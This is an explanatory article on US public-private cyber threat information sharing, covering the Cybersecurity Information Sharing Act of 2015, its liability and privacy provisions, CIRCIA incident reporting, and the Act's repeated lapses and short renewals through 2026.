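# Public-private threat information sharing and operational collaboration in US cyber defense

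## Why companies and the government share cyber threat information

In cyber threat information sharing, companies and government agencies tell each other what they have learned about attacks on computer networks. Companies own most of the US networks that foreign states and criminals attack, so the first evidence of an intrusion is usually in a company's logs. Agencies know who the attackers are, what they are after, and sometimes what they plan next. Since 1998, officials and industries have set up a series of arrangements to combine this knowledge. Much of the legal protection for these arrangements comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act), which is next due to expire on 11 December 2026.

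The literature uses the abbreviation CISA for both a law and an agency. Congress debated the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 under those initials, and lawyers still use them. *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?* (2025), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, uses "CISA 2015" throughout. In November 2018 Congress created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that leads civilian cyber defense. CISA without a year now normally means the agency, so "the 2015 Act" is the safer name for the law.

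### What each side sees

Suppose a bank's security team notices an employee's computer contacting an unfamiliar server every ten minutes through the night. The team finds a malicious program on the machine, removes it and blocks the server's address. The bank's logs don't show whether the intruder was a thief or a foreign intelligence service. Three weeks earlier, the same server was directing malware inside an electric utility. The utility's staff know that the intruders there got in through a fake invoice, stole an administrator's password and spent days copying diagrams of the control systems. An intelligence agency may know from intercepted messages which group rents the server and that the group rents a dozen others.

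Each of them can use what the others have. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) quotes Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, as saying that "one organization's detection is another's protection." The bank learns to check its administrators' accounts, since the intruders may still hold a working password after the cleanup. The utility learns that its attackers are still active and are interested in finance. The agency learns of two victims it could not see. A hospital that nobody has attacked yet can block all thirteen addresses tonight.

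The case is hypothetical but typical. *Cybersecurity and Information Sharing*, a March 2015 Congressional Research Service report, describes a similar one in which the FBI gives banks the internet addresses of computers that have already flooded other financial firms with junk traffic.

### Indicators, methods and context

The address of a server used in an attack is an indicator, the simplest kind of threat information to share. In April 2015, a group of security professionals listed the indicators they routinely exchanged in a letter that appears in the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2016* (2015). The list includes the names, sizes and locations of malware files, their hashes (short fingerprints computed from a file's contents), changes to a computer's configuration settings, and the addresses of servers that host malware or receive stolen data.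 A firewall can act on an indicator within seconds and without human judgment. But indicators go out of date quickly, because an attacker can rent another server or alter a file enough to change its hash.

A method is how the attacker works, such as sending a fake invoice, then getting an administrator's password, then searching for diagrams. Methods are harder to change than addresses, so knowing them stays useful longer, though an analyst has to turn the description into something that a company's own systems can detect. Defenders mostly describe methods using terms from ATT&CK, a public catalog of attacker behavior that the nonprofit MITRE maintains. Mascellino reports that CISA rewrote its incident reporting form in ATT&CK terms in November 2026, hoping to link incidents that would otherwise look unrelated.

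The rest of the shared information is context, such as who is attacking, why, and whom they are likely to target next. It is useful to people rather than firewalls. For example, a security chief can use it to decide whether one infected computer justifies a weekend's work by forty people. Government agencies hold much of the best context but often classify it because it can reveal how they obtained it.

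The legal term "cyber threat indicator" is broader than the engineers' term. In *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2015), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence explained that it means information necessary to describe or identify any item on a list, including suspicious probing of a network, methods of defeating a security control, vulnerabilities, the channels through which attackers direct malware, and the harm an incident caused, including a description of the stolen data. The term therefore covers both addresses and methods, but it covers context less clearly. An attacker's identity would probably have to qualify under the catch-all item, "any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat," and a motive may not qualify at all.

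### Who holds what

CISA, the civilian hub, collects reports from companies, publishes warnings and helps victims. It inherited these jobs from an older DHS directorate that had run a round-the-clock watch center since 2009. Much of what CISA knows comes from others because it is neither a spy agency nor a police force. The FBI investigates computer crime and learns from victims, informants and seized servers. It also has to protect its cases, since warning other companies early can tip off a suspect. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and helps secure military and classified networks. Of the three agencies, it is the most likely to know what a foreign government's hackers intend, but its information is the hardest to release.

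Companies in the same industry pool threat information through an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), a member organization that is usually a nonprofit. People who know each other also share a lot by phone and email. The Congressional Research Service notes that the most valuable information often comes from peers, including direct competitors, because the same criminals tend to target all of them. A security vendor or cloud provider whose software runs on thousands of customers' machines can see one attack in many places at once, and it can protect all those customers without involving the government. It also sells what it learns, which makes it harder to persuade it to share that information for free.

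Information can travel from government to companies, between companies, or from companies to government, and the obstacles differ by direction. DHS already had ample legal authority to share information with companies before 2015, but every agency that owned part of a warning had to review it. These reviews could leave the warning out of date or without the details that made it useful. The Senate committee blamed "overclassification and parochialism" for keeping useful knowledge inside the government. Companies faced legal obstacles when sharing information with each other and with agencies.

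### The legal fears

Information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) date from 1998, when President Clinton's Presidential Decision Directive 63 called for one in each major industry. The directive gave companies a place to share threat information, but it didn't change the statutes that made their lawyers wary of sharing it. Congress had written those statutes to address other problems.

Wiretap law was the most technical worry. The Wiretap Act prohibits intercepting the contents of a communication in transit, and violators can face prosecution and civil damages. Scanning incoming email for malicious code can closely resemble interception. A provider may intercept messages to protect its own rights and property, but the Justice Department's lawyers read that exception as excluding the protection of others, which is the purpose of sharing. Consent can also make interception lawful, but some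 states required it from every party to a communication, including the attacker. The Stored Communications Act limits when companies that offer email or storage to the public can give customer records to the government, and lawyers disagreed about whether an attacker's internet address counted as such a record.

How much this mattered depended on who was sharing the information and what it contained. The bank in the example could have sent the server's address to the utility with little legal risk under either statute, because an address is not the contents of a message and the bank is not a public email provider. An internet provider that wanted to forward whole malicious emails to the FBI faced a real legal risk.

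Antitrust law makes lawyers wary whenever competitors coordinate. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried to settle the matter with a joint statement that sharing technical threat data was unlikely to raise competition concerns. The statement did not bar private parties from suing, and they collect triple damages if they win.

Companies also feared that anything they gave an agency, including trade secrets and embarrassing information, might become public under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). An earlier statute exempted "critical infrastructure information" that companies volunteered to DHS, but it covered only infrastructure vital to the nation. Companies also had to submit the material to a particular office with specific certifications, a procedure better suited to a document than to a stream of internet addresses.

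Companies dealing with the government perhaps feared regulators most. The standard cautionary example is LabMD, a Georgia medical laboratory. In 2010 a cyber-intelligence company told the government that billing data on nearly 9,000 LabMD patients was exposed on a file-sharing network, and the FTC used the tip to open an investigation. The case is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because LabMD itself had shared nothing, but it does show that information supplied for security can reach enforcement lawyers.

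The last risk was lawsuits by customers and shareholders. Negligence depends partly on whether a company could have foreseen the harm, so a company that received a warning and ignored it would lose its best defense and be in a worse legal position than one that was never warned. The Congressional Research Service nonetheless judged the added risk fairly small, because courts tended to dismiss negligence claims over purely financial losses.

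It described some of the legal concerns as generally more theoretical than actual, but they still had an effect. In a survey it cites of more than 700 security practitioners, half gave potential liability as the main reason for not joining a sharing initiative. In a similar survey, over a quarter named antitrust among their central reasons. People may find a legal reason more comfortable to give than a commercial one, though.

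The security professionals who wrote to Congress in April 2015 said they needed no new legal authority because they already shared indicators with each other and with the government while obeying privacy law. They objected to the breadth of the bills, which would let companies share far more than the short technical list above, including personal information. They warned that sharing more personal data would cause more false alarms and give criminals more to steal. Later events support them on the narrow legal point. When the 2015 Act lapsed for a time in 2025, Morrison Foerster advised that sharing was still permissible, though riskier. For simple indicators, then, the Act mainly lowered the legal risk of something companies could already do. It mattered more for message contents and for providers that serve the public, where the older statutes did restrict sharing.

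### The failed bills of 2011 to 2014

Congress took four years to pass a law that addressed these fears. The Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act (CISPA), introduced in November 2011, passed the House in April 2012 by 248 votes to 168, but the Senate did not take it up. The Senate's broader Cybersecurity Act of 2012 twice failed to win the votes needed to end debate. The House passed CISPA again in April 2013, by 288 to 127, and the Senate again did not take it up.

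Less than two months later, the first of Edward Snowden's disclosures about NSA surveillance appeared. The disclosures damaged technology companies' reputation with customers and made it harder to defend any bill that sent private data to the government. The Senate Intelligence Committee approved a successor bill in 2014, but the full Senate never voted on it, as Senator Dianne Feinstein later complained in the Congressional Record. Congress did write the DHS watch center into law that year, but it did not give companies the protection from lawsuits that they wanted.

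A run of very large breaches increased support for a law on sharing threat information. The health insurer Anthem disclosed one in February 2015, and the federal Office of Personnel Management disclosed another in June. The House passed two sharing bills in April by wide margins. In the Senate, an attempt to attach the Intelligence Committee's bill to the annual defense bill failed on 11 June, after Feinstein, one of its sponsors, had called the maneuver a mistake and Senator Ron Wyden had attacked both the procedure and the bill. The Senate passed the bill on 27 October, and in December Congress included a compromise version in a spending law. The resulting act authorizes companies to monitor their networks and share what they find, and shields them from lawsuits over doing so if they follow its requirements.

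In November 2015, between the Senate vote and the final law, a second Congressional Research Service report, *Cybersecurity and Information Sharing*, warned that companies' resistance to sharing might still not fall much, citing security departments' long habit of secrecy.

### Reporting after an attack

Sharing under the 2015 Act is voluntary, whereas a later law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), makes reporting compulsory. The two are easy to confuse because companies send information to CISA under both. SolarWinds, a Russian espionage campaign that spread through a software update, and the ransomware attack that shut the Colonial Pipeline in 2021 had shown how little the government learned when it relied on voluntary reporting, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026).

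The 2015 Act lets the bank send the server's address to anyone on the first night, before it knows whether it has lost anything. CIRCIA requires a covered company to report a serious incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) contrasts the continual sharing in every direction under the 2015 Act with the occasional, one-way reporting under CIRCIA. An indicator shared voluntarily may stop the next attack. Incident reports let the government count attacks and see patterns in them, but they help the next victim only if CISA quickly turns them into warnings.

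CIRCIA also lets CISA subpoena companies that do not report, which is in tension with its role as a trusted partner. In exchange, the law keeps reports out of FOIA releases and bars regulators from using them as evidence in enforcement actions. In an interview for *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026), Frank Balonis of the security company Kiteworks pointed out that these protections do not cover the underlying incident or what a company hands over under subpoena. He put the number of organizations in scope at about 316,000, across 16 sectors.

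Companies do not yet have to report cyber incidents to CISA under its new rule, because the duty begins only when the final version takes effect. CISA published a draft in April 2024 but missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and later targets of May and September 2026. The final version went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and Mascellino found it still pending on 10 November. Such a review can take up to 90 days, according to Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026), so this one could last until the end of December. The text is not public, and the law firm Wiley, in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026), could not tell how far CISA had met companies' requests for a narrower rule. For now, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA. Defense contractors must report separately to the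 Pentagon, and most other companies can choose whether to tell CISA about an attack.

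## What the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 permits and protects

A company that decides to tell CISA, or anyone else, about an attack will usually want to do so under the 2015 Act. The Act permits companies to take certain actions regardless of other laws and protects them from some of the consequences. The protection is narrower than the permission, and its extent depends on what the company sends and who receives it.

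### Permission to monitor, defend and share

The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* permits a private company to monitor computer systems, operate defensive measures on them, and share indicators and defensive measures with others. Each permission applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law," so it overrides the wiretap and stored-communications statutes where they conflict. The U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption* also overrides state laws that restrict the same activities.

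The act lets a company monitor its own systems and the information they store or carry. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) defines "monitor" broadly to include acquiring, scanning and possessing information, so monitoring can include the contents of email. A security vendor may also monitor a customer's network if the customer agrees in writing. No one else has to consent, even where state wiretap law would otherwise require it.

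A defensive measure is anything applied to a system that detects, prevents or mitigates a threat or vulnerability, even a simple firewall rule that blocks one kind of traffic. A company may operate such measures on its own systems to protect its rights or property, or on someone else's with written consent. The definition excludes any measure that destroys, disables or substantially harms a system whose owner has not consented, or that gives unauthorized access to it. The bank in the earlier example may therefore block the attackers' server, but it may not log in to that server and delete the stolen passwords, even if it damages nothing else. Any unauthorized access disqualifies a measure, but a side effect on a stranger's computer does so only if the harm is substantial.

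This limit rules out "hacking back," or breaking into an attacker's computers in response to an attack. The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024) notes that Congress said so in the explanatory statement that accompanied the law. Many of the computers used to attack a company belong to other victims, so the rule protects them as well as the attackers.

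The sharing permission also covers state and local governments and nonprofits, but not foreign governments. Covered parties may exchange indicators and defensive measures with each other or with the federal government. The recipient must respect any lawful restriction the sender attaches, so a company can give a rival an indicator on condition that the rival doesn't pass it on.

All of these activities must serve a "cybersecurity purpose," meaning the protection of a system, or the information on it, from a threat or vulnerability. The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice give the example of a compromised software supplier. A researcher who names the supplier to its customers so that they can check their networks has a cybersecurity purpose, but a competitor who spreads the name to sell its own product does not.

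Participation is voluntary. The Act, as codified in the U.S. Code, does not let agencies demand information or require it in exchange for a warning, a grant or a contract. Companies that choose not to participate incur no liability for that choice. However, voluntarily sharing an indicator does not satisfy a duty to report an incident under another law.

### What counts as an indicator

The Act's permission to share covers only indicators and defensive measures, so what may be shared under it depends heavily on the definition of an indicator. Information qualifies as an indicator if it is necessary to describe or identify something on the statutory list. The examples below follow nonbinding guidance from the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice.

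| Item on the list | Example |
|---|---|
| Malicious reconnaissance | Log entries showing that one internet address is probing a website for an unpatched flaw |
| A method of defeating a security control or exploiting a vulnerability | A technique for getting into an industrial control system |
| A security vulnerability | A flaw that a software publisher finds in its own product |
| A method of tricking a legitimate user into defeating a security control | The sender, link and attachment of a phishing email |
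| Malicious command and control | The addresses of servers that direct a network of hijacked computers |
| The actual or potential harm from an incident | The types of engineering files that an intruder copied |
| Any other attribute of a threat, if no other law prohibits disclosing it | The time at which an intruder got in |

Any combination of these also counts. Unlike the other items in the table, the last one, a catch-all, does not override other laws. A provider can share a command server's address even if the Stored Communications Act would otherwise prohibit it. If information fits only the catch-all, the provider must first check the older statutes, as it would have before the 2015 Act. An attacker's identity taken from customer records may well fit only the catch-all.

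The Act's definition of a threat excludes conduct that the First Amendment protects and conduct that only violates consumer terms of service. The second exclusion matters for companies whose rivals copy their AI models by querying them.

The word "necessary" rules out bulk sharing. A company that sends an agency a full copy of an infected computer's hard drive, or a week of unfiltered network logs, is probably sharing more than the Act covers, because most of that data has nothing to do with the attack. The company can extract the indicators and share those instead.

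An indicator can include context needed to make sense of the threat. A company reporting strange logins may include examples of the same user's normal ones for comparison. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Justice added advice that, in their view, an indicator can often include a victim's name. For instance, a cloud provider that notices an attacker using servers rented from it might give the government a list of the organizations under attack so that officials can warn them. However, the Act's definition of an indicator doesn't mention victims, and a court could read it more narrowly.

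### Removing personal information

Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove any personal information that isn't directly related to the threat. It can review the indicator manually or use software configured to remove such information. The duty applies only to what the company "knows at the time of sharing" to be personal information about a specific individual, or to identify one.

This requirement is easy to meet. A company that overlooks a name in a malware file has not broken the rule, because it didn't know the name was there. It also doesn't have to remove data merely because someone could link it to a person, as rules on "personally identifiable information" often require. Congress did not impose a duty to investigate or a "should have known" standard, which would have exposed companies to later disputes over how hard they had looked.

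Personal information can stay if it is directly related to the threat. In a phishing email, that usually means the sender's address, the subject line, the malicious link and the text. Recipients' names usually have to be removed, and a job title or a general description such as "senior management" will often do instead. But if attackers send phishing emails from one employee's hijacked account at a large corporation, other companies can't block every message from that corporation. They need the specific address, so the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice treat it as directly related to the threat.

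The two departments also list kinds of information that are seldom related to an attack, such as medical records, personnel files, school transcripts, credit histories and data about children under 13. An indicator can still describe such material in general terms. For example, a hospital could warn others that a phishing email quoted the recipient's medical history, but omit the recipient's identity and the medical details.

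The duty as written applies to indicators, not to defensive measures. The departments advise companies to treat both the same way because a defensive measure often contains an indicator. For example, a rule that blocks mail from a certain address contains that address.

A company that knowingly leaves irrelevant personal information in an indicator it shares loses the Act's protections for that disclosure and is subject to any privacy law that would otherwise apply. The Act adds no penalty of its own. Everyone who passes the indicator on must separately meet the requirement to remove personal information they know is irrelevant.

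### The bar on lawsuits and why the route matters

The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* contains the protection that companies wanted most. It requires courts to promptly dismiss any suit against a private entity over monitoring, or over sharing or receiving indicators and defensive measures, if the entity followed the Act's requirements. The U.S. Code also preserves this protection after the Act expires for anything a company did beforehand.

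The Act's liability protection doesn't cover operating a defensive measure. The text bars suits only over monitoring, sharing and receiving, although the Congressional Research Service includes "implementing protective actions" among the shielded activities. If a company's new firewall rule wrongly cuts off a customer for two days and the customer sues, the company can argue that the Act authorized the rule and can raise its ordinary defenses, but it can't use the liability provision to have the case dismissed.

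The Act's bar on lawsuits doesn't cover the break-in itself. People whose data was stolen can still sue the company for poor security, but not for giving CISA the details of the attack. The Act only partly resolves the old worry that a company could be sued for ignoring a warning it received. It protects the receipt of a warning and creates no duty to act on it, but it leaves in place any duty that ordinary negligence law might impose.

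The Act leaves existing contracts in force, including promises of confidentiality to customers, but it also bars lawsuits over sharing that complies with its terms. It is unclear how a court would reconcile the two provisions. A careful company would write an exception for threat sharing into its contracts.

The bar on lawsuits protects only private entities. Under the U.S. Code, a state or local government counts as a private entity when it provides utility services, so a city's water department can claim the protection but its police department cannot.

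To get the bar on lawsuits when sharing with the federal government, a company generally has to use the DHS process described in the U.S. Code. CISA runs the process and accepts submissions by automated feed, web form or ordinary email, with no special wording required. A company can keep the protection without using this process in two cases. It may talk to any federal agency about an indicator it has already shared, to describe the threat or develop a defense. A regulated company may also talk to its federal regulator about a threat, whether or not it has shared anything before.

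A company's liability protection can therefore depend on which agency it contacts first. If it sends an indicator to CISA and then discusses it with the FBI, both steps are protected. If it goes to the FBI first, that step is not protected, even if an agent immediately forwards the message to CISA. The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice also read the exceptions narrowly, as protecting only the indicators and defensive measures in a conversation.

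The departments note that reporting a crime to law enforcement generally raises no liability issues, so the difference probably matters most to providers that hold other people's messages.

Congress designed the process to favor a civilian agency. The president may set up a second process at another agency, but not at the Defense Department or the NSA.

### Antitrust, public records, privilege and official use

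The antitrust exemption lets private entities, including competitors, exchange indicators and defensive measures and help each other prevent, investigate or mitigate a threat. Analysts from two banks can therefore work on an intrusion together. Unlike the agencies' 2014 joint statement, the exemption also applies in private suits. It doesn't cover price-fixing, boycotts or dividing up a market, and competitors may not use threat sharing to exchange prices, customer lists or business plans.

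Indicators that a company gives the government under the Act are exempt from disclosure under FOIA and state public records laws, and officials have no discretion to release them. Sharing under the Act does not require the certifications that made the older protection for critical infrastructure information awkward to use. Companies can still use both schemes at once, and have reason to, because the older one prevents direct use of the material in a civil suit without the company's consent and the 2015 Act does not.

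Lawyers often direct breach investigations, so the findings may be privileged. Showing privileged work to an outsider can waive the privilege, which would let an opponent in court demand to see it. Under the U.S. Code, giving indicators to the federal government does not waive any privilege or trade secret protection. This provision does not cover sharing with an ISAC or another company, so a lawyer might approve sending a finding to CISA but object to sending it to a competitor.

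The limit on regulators is harder to interpret. Federal, state and local governments may not use shared indicators to regulate a company's lawful activities or what it does to comply with mandatory standards, including through enforcement actions. They may use the indicators to inform rules about information system security. The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice interpret the limit to mean that no agency can base an enforcement action on a shared indicator. The word "lawful" leaves some doubt about that reading, because a regulator bringing an enforcement action nearly always alleges that the company broke the law. The limit also applies to the indicator rather than the incident, so a regulator who learns of a breach from a newspaper can still pursue it.

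The Act permits the federal government to use shared indicators for cybersecurity, to identify the source of a threat, and to respond to a specific threat of death, serious bodily harm or serious economic harm, or to a serious threat to a child. Prosecutors may use them in cases arising from specific threats of those kinds, and in cases of computer fraud, identity theft, espionage or theft of trade secrets. The Act prohibits any other federal use.

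These restrictions apply only to information shared under the Act. A company can still report a crime to the FBI in the ordinary way, and the Act does not limit what the FBI does with that report, even if it contains the same indicators.

### One company and four recipients

Suppose criminals have copied a payroll software company's login page onto a rented server and emailed the company's customers a link to it, along with an attachment containing malware. Several customers entered their passwords, and the criminals used them. The company now has the server's address, a sample of the malware, and a log with the name of every customer who signed in that week.

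The company can send the address unaltered, because an address used to trick people into giving up their passwords is clearly an indicator and identifies no customer. If the server belongs to a small business that the criminals also hacked, the company may be able to name that business too, provided the name is needed to describe the threat.

The malware also qualifies, but the company should check it before sharing it. Malware sometimes contains a victim's username or a stolen file, and the company must remove any such detail that it knows about and that isn't directly related to the threat. The company keeps its protections if it shares a detail that nobody noticed.

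Most of the log records customers' ordinary activity, so the company can't send all of it under the Act. It can extract the entries that show the criminals signing in, keep the times, source addresses and sequence of actions, and delete the customers' names. It could add that the criminals targeted people who approve payments, so that other companies know whom to warn. If the criminals took over a customer's email account and are now sending phishing messages from it, the company can leave that address in.

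Once the company has done this and secured the material against unauthorized access, it may send the package to any of the recipients below. The permission to share overrides conflicting laws whoever the recipient is, but the other protections depend on the recipient.

| Recipient | Bar on lawsuits | Antitrust exemption | Exempt from public records laws | Privilege preserved | Limits on official use |
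|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, by feed, form or email | Yes | Not relevant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FBI | Only when following up on an indicator already sent to CISA or to the company's regulator | Not relevant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ISAC | Yes | Yes | Once a copy reaches a government | No | Once a copy reaches a government |
| A rival | Yes | Yes | Once a copy reaches a government | No | Once a copy reaches a government |

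An ISAC is normally a private entity, so a company that shares threat information with one gets the Act's protection from lawsuits even if the ISAC never shares anything with the government. If the ISAC later forwards the information improperly, only the ISAC loses its protection.

If the log went to a rival, leaving the customers' names in it would breach the duty to remove personal information. It would also give the rival something close to a customer list, which the antitrust exemption doesn't cover.

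The FBI may want the complete log, including names, to find other victims. The company can provide it in a criminal investigation, but the Act neither authorizes nor protects that disclosure. The Stored Communications Act and other privacy laws apply as they did before 2015, and the company's lawyers may prefer to wait for a subpoena or a warrant. To act quickly and stay legally safe, the company would do best to email the cleaned package to CISA, then call the FBI about it, then send it to the ISAC.

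### The privacy objections and the inspectors general's evidence

Privacy and limits on government use of shared data were among the main subjects of debate in 2015. After the Snowden disclosures, some critics feared that sharing threat data would assist government surveillance, according to *Cybersecurity sunset*, from the law firm A&O Shearman. These critics thought the Act could let agencies receive, through voluntary sharing, data they would otherwise need a court order to collect.

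The text gives this fear some basis. The permission to share overrides privacy statutes, and the duty to remove personal information depends on what the company knows. Choosing a civilian agency as the point of entry also offers less protection than it seems to. Under the U.S. Code, DHS has to relay indicators from its real-time process automatically to a group of other agencies, including the Defense Department. The NSA is part of that department, so it receives the indicators even though it can't run the point of entry. Controls may delay or modify an indicator on the way only if the heads of all these agencies agree.

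The other objection was that officials could use shared information far beyond cybersecurity. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, warned that they could use it to investigate and prosecute people under the Espionage Act and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, both of which it considered prone to abuse. The 2015 law's list of permitted uses does include both. The phrase "serious economic harm" could widen the list further, since many ordinary frauds cause such harm.

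Supporters could point to the Act's safeguards. Indicators are mostly technical, and the Act limits their use to listed purposes. The attorney general and the secretary of homeland security must issue privacy guidelines that limit how long agencies keep personal information and provide for destroying what is irrelevant. Federal agencies must screen indicators before passing them on and notify any American whose personal information they share in violation of the Act.

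The main evidence on how this has worked is the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (AUD-2025-001, December 2025). Congress requires the inspectors general of six departments and the intelligence community to report jointly every two years, and this edition covers 2023 and 2024. It confirms that the NSA received indicators from CISA's automated feed and contains no sign that those indicators carried irrelevant personal information. Officials at all seven agencies stated that they had neither received nor shared notices about a failure to remove such information, and that activities under the Act had not harmed Americans' privacy or civil liberties.

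That is somewhat reassuring, but most of it is the agencies' own account. The inspectors general interviewed officials, reviewed policies and tested examples of shared information "as needed," but did not publish how many examples they tested or how they chose them. Their report's summary lists the absence of irrelevant personal information as a finding, but the body attributes it to officials' statements. The depth of the work also varied. The inspectors general for Defense and the Treasury conducted audits under government auditing standards, and Justice's followed the principles of those standards. The other four, including the one for Homeland Security, which runs the feed, used the standards for inspections and evaluations.

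Counting notices is a weak test because a notice exists only if somebody spots the personal information and reports it, and DHS received more than ten million indicators in 2024. A company that doesn't know it is sending a name also hasn't violated the Act, so the data could contain a fair number of names even if every company complied. The stronger reason to doubt that there are many is that the automated feed uses standardized fields for things like addresses and file hashes, which leave little room for a person's details.

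There is less evidence about prosecutions. Congress asked how many times a federal agency had used shared information to prosecute one of the listed offenses. Justice Department officials told the auditors that the department doesn't track this, and that it couldn't credit a case solely to information shared under the Act because evidence may come from several sources. Senior prosecutors who review computer intrusion cases could not recall any in which such information was used as evidence.

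CDT's fear about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act looks exaggerated as far as trials are concerned, because those prosecutors would probably remember if shared indicators had regularly turned up in hacking trials. But they review intrusion cases, so their recollections are weak evidence about espionage or trade secret cases. Investigators could also have used shared indicators that never appeared at trial. For example, an agent could use a shared address to identify a suspect, get a warrant for the suspect's email and build the whole case on the email. CDT had objected to the use of indicators in investigations as well as prosecutions, and the Justice Department has no figures for either.

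## Lapses and short renewals of the legal protections

All of these protections have an end date. Congress included a sunset clause in 2015 because it was worried about the powers in the Act, according to Lawfare (2025), a national security law publication. The original term ran out on 30 September 2025. Congress has since let the Act lapse twice and renewed it three times, each time for eight months or less.

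### The sequence of lapses and renewals

| Date | What happened | New end date |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The original term ended, just before a long government shutdown | None |
| 12 November 2025 | The law that ended the shutdown revived the Act | 30 January 2026 |
| 30 January 2026 | The Act lapsed again, alongside a partial shutdown | None |
| 3 February 2026 | A spending law revived it | 30 September 2026 |
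| 1 September 2026 | The House cleared a stopgap spending bill that extended it before it could lapse | 11 December 2026 |

The first lapse lasted six weeks, and the second ran from a Saturday to the following Tuesday. None of the renewals changed what the Act permits or protects. In November 2025, a single sentence in U.S. Congress' *Public Law 119-37* (2025) replaced the old expiry date with a new one. The February law also changed only the date, according to the law firm blog Inside Privacy. For the latest extension, the Senate attached a stopgap funding bill to a bill on trade with Africa (Congressional Record, 2026). DiMolfetta (2026) reported the new expiry date, 11 December, in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

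Every renewal has been part of a spending law, but a spending law renews the Act only if Congress includes a provision extending it. The Department of Homeland Security had no regular funding from 14 February to 30 April 2026, according to Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, but the Act stayed in force throughout because the February law had already extended it. A stopgap this December without such a provision would keep CISA open but let the protections lapse.

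Government funding also runs out on 11 December. Trapnell found that lawmakers expected another stopgap lasting until February or March, though four senators said they would oppose one that kept funding the war with Iran without restrictions. A fourth short renewal therefore seems the most likely outcome for the Act, but a third lapse is a real possibility.

### Why Congress has not passed a long renewal

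Both parties and the administration support a long renewal. The main obstacle is Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. Paul wants any long-term renewal to include an amendment against government pressure on speech. In an interview for Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he said the amendment would make it illegal to send the FBI to a social media company's headquarters to threaten it. He objects partly to CISA's attempts under President Biden to influence how platforms handled posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election.

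Gary Peters of Michigan, the committee's senior Democrat, calls Paul "the impediment" and has accused him of confusing the Act with the agency that shares its initials. Peters has a point about what the Act does. It covers technical information about attacks, its definition of a threat excludes speech that the First Amendment protects, and it doesn't authorize anyone to ask a platform to remove a post. But Paul could understand all this and still act as he does, because a law that many people want and that keeps expiring gives him leverage for unrelated demands.

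The administration shares Paul's complaint but not his method. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reported in November that the administration's senior cyber officials want a plain extension. The administration also takes credit for ending the agency's work on disinformation. The Biden administration maintained that this work had not infringed on free speech and that it had ended the work anyway. If the practice is already over, Paul's amendment would mainly bind future administrations, which may be why he wants it in statute.

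As chairman, Paul can keep a bill off his committee's agenda, and in 2025 he canceled a meeting at which Peters expected the committee to take up renewal. The short extensions went around him in spending bills. Several longer texts are waiting:

- Peters's first bill would extend the Act unchanged through fiscal year 2035.
- His second, introduced during the 2025 shutdown, would do the same, rename the Act and expressly apply the liability protections to the period of the lapse.
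- A House bill from Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs that chamber's Homeland Security Committee, would renew the Act through 2035 with some changes. The committee approved it unanimously in 2025, but Roll Call found in October 2026 that the full House had not taken it up.
- The House version of the annual defense authorization bill contains a ten-year extension. The Senate version does not.

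The defense bill is the most promising of these because Congress passes one every year. The House approved its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). On 1 November, 35 business groups wrote to the leaders of the two armed services committees asking them to keep the ten-year extension in the final text. They argued that AI systems can now find and exploit flaws so quickly that defenders must be able to act without legal hesitation. But the previous year's compromise defense bill left the renewal out, according to Akin's *Cyber Protections Set to Advance in Must-Pass Defense Legislation*, and Starks reports that Paul has objected to earlier attempts to use this route. Negotiators do not appear to have released this year's final text by 6 December.

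Apart from Paul's amendment, Congress has to decide how long any renewal should last. The Congressional Research Service says a short extension would let Congress see how the Act works alongside newer laws such as CIRCIA, while a long one would give companies certainty. Congress might also want to change the Act's text. The current definitions don't explicitly mention industrial control equipment or the routers that connect networks, both of which attackers now target, and they don't mention AI. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group through which companies share threat intelligence, favors a medium-term renewal of the existing text so that Congress has time to update it.

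The next Congress may find this easier because Peters is retiring and Paul may not chair the committee next year, but neither change can happen before 11 December.

### What protected companies during the gaps

*6 USC 1510* continued to protect information that companies had shared before a lapse, but they had to rely on pre-2015 law for anything they shared during one.

For the payroll software company in the earlier example, the effect of the lapse would have depended on what it wanted to share. If it had found the criminals' server in October 2025, it could have given the address to CISA, an ISAC or a rival, because no older statute prohibited that. It could probably have shared the malware too. It would have needed legal advice before sharing the log entries. If the Stored Communications Act applied to the company, it could have argued that it was protecting its own property, since the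 criminals had copied its login page. Protecting other companies would have been a weaker argument. Any company that scanned message contents also had to consider state consent laws again.
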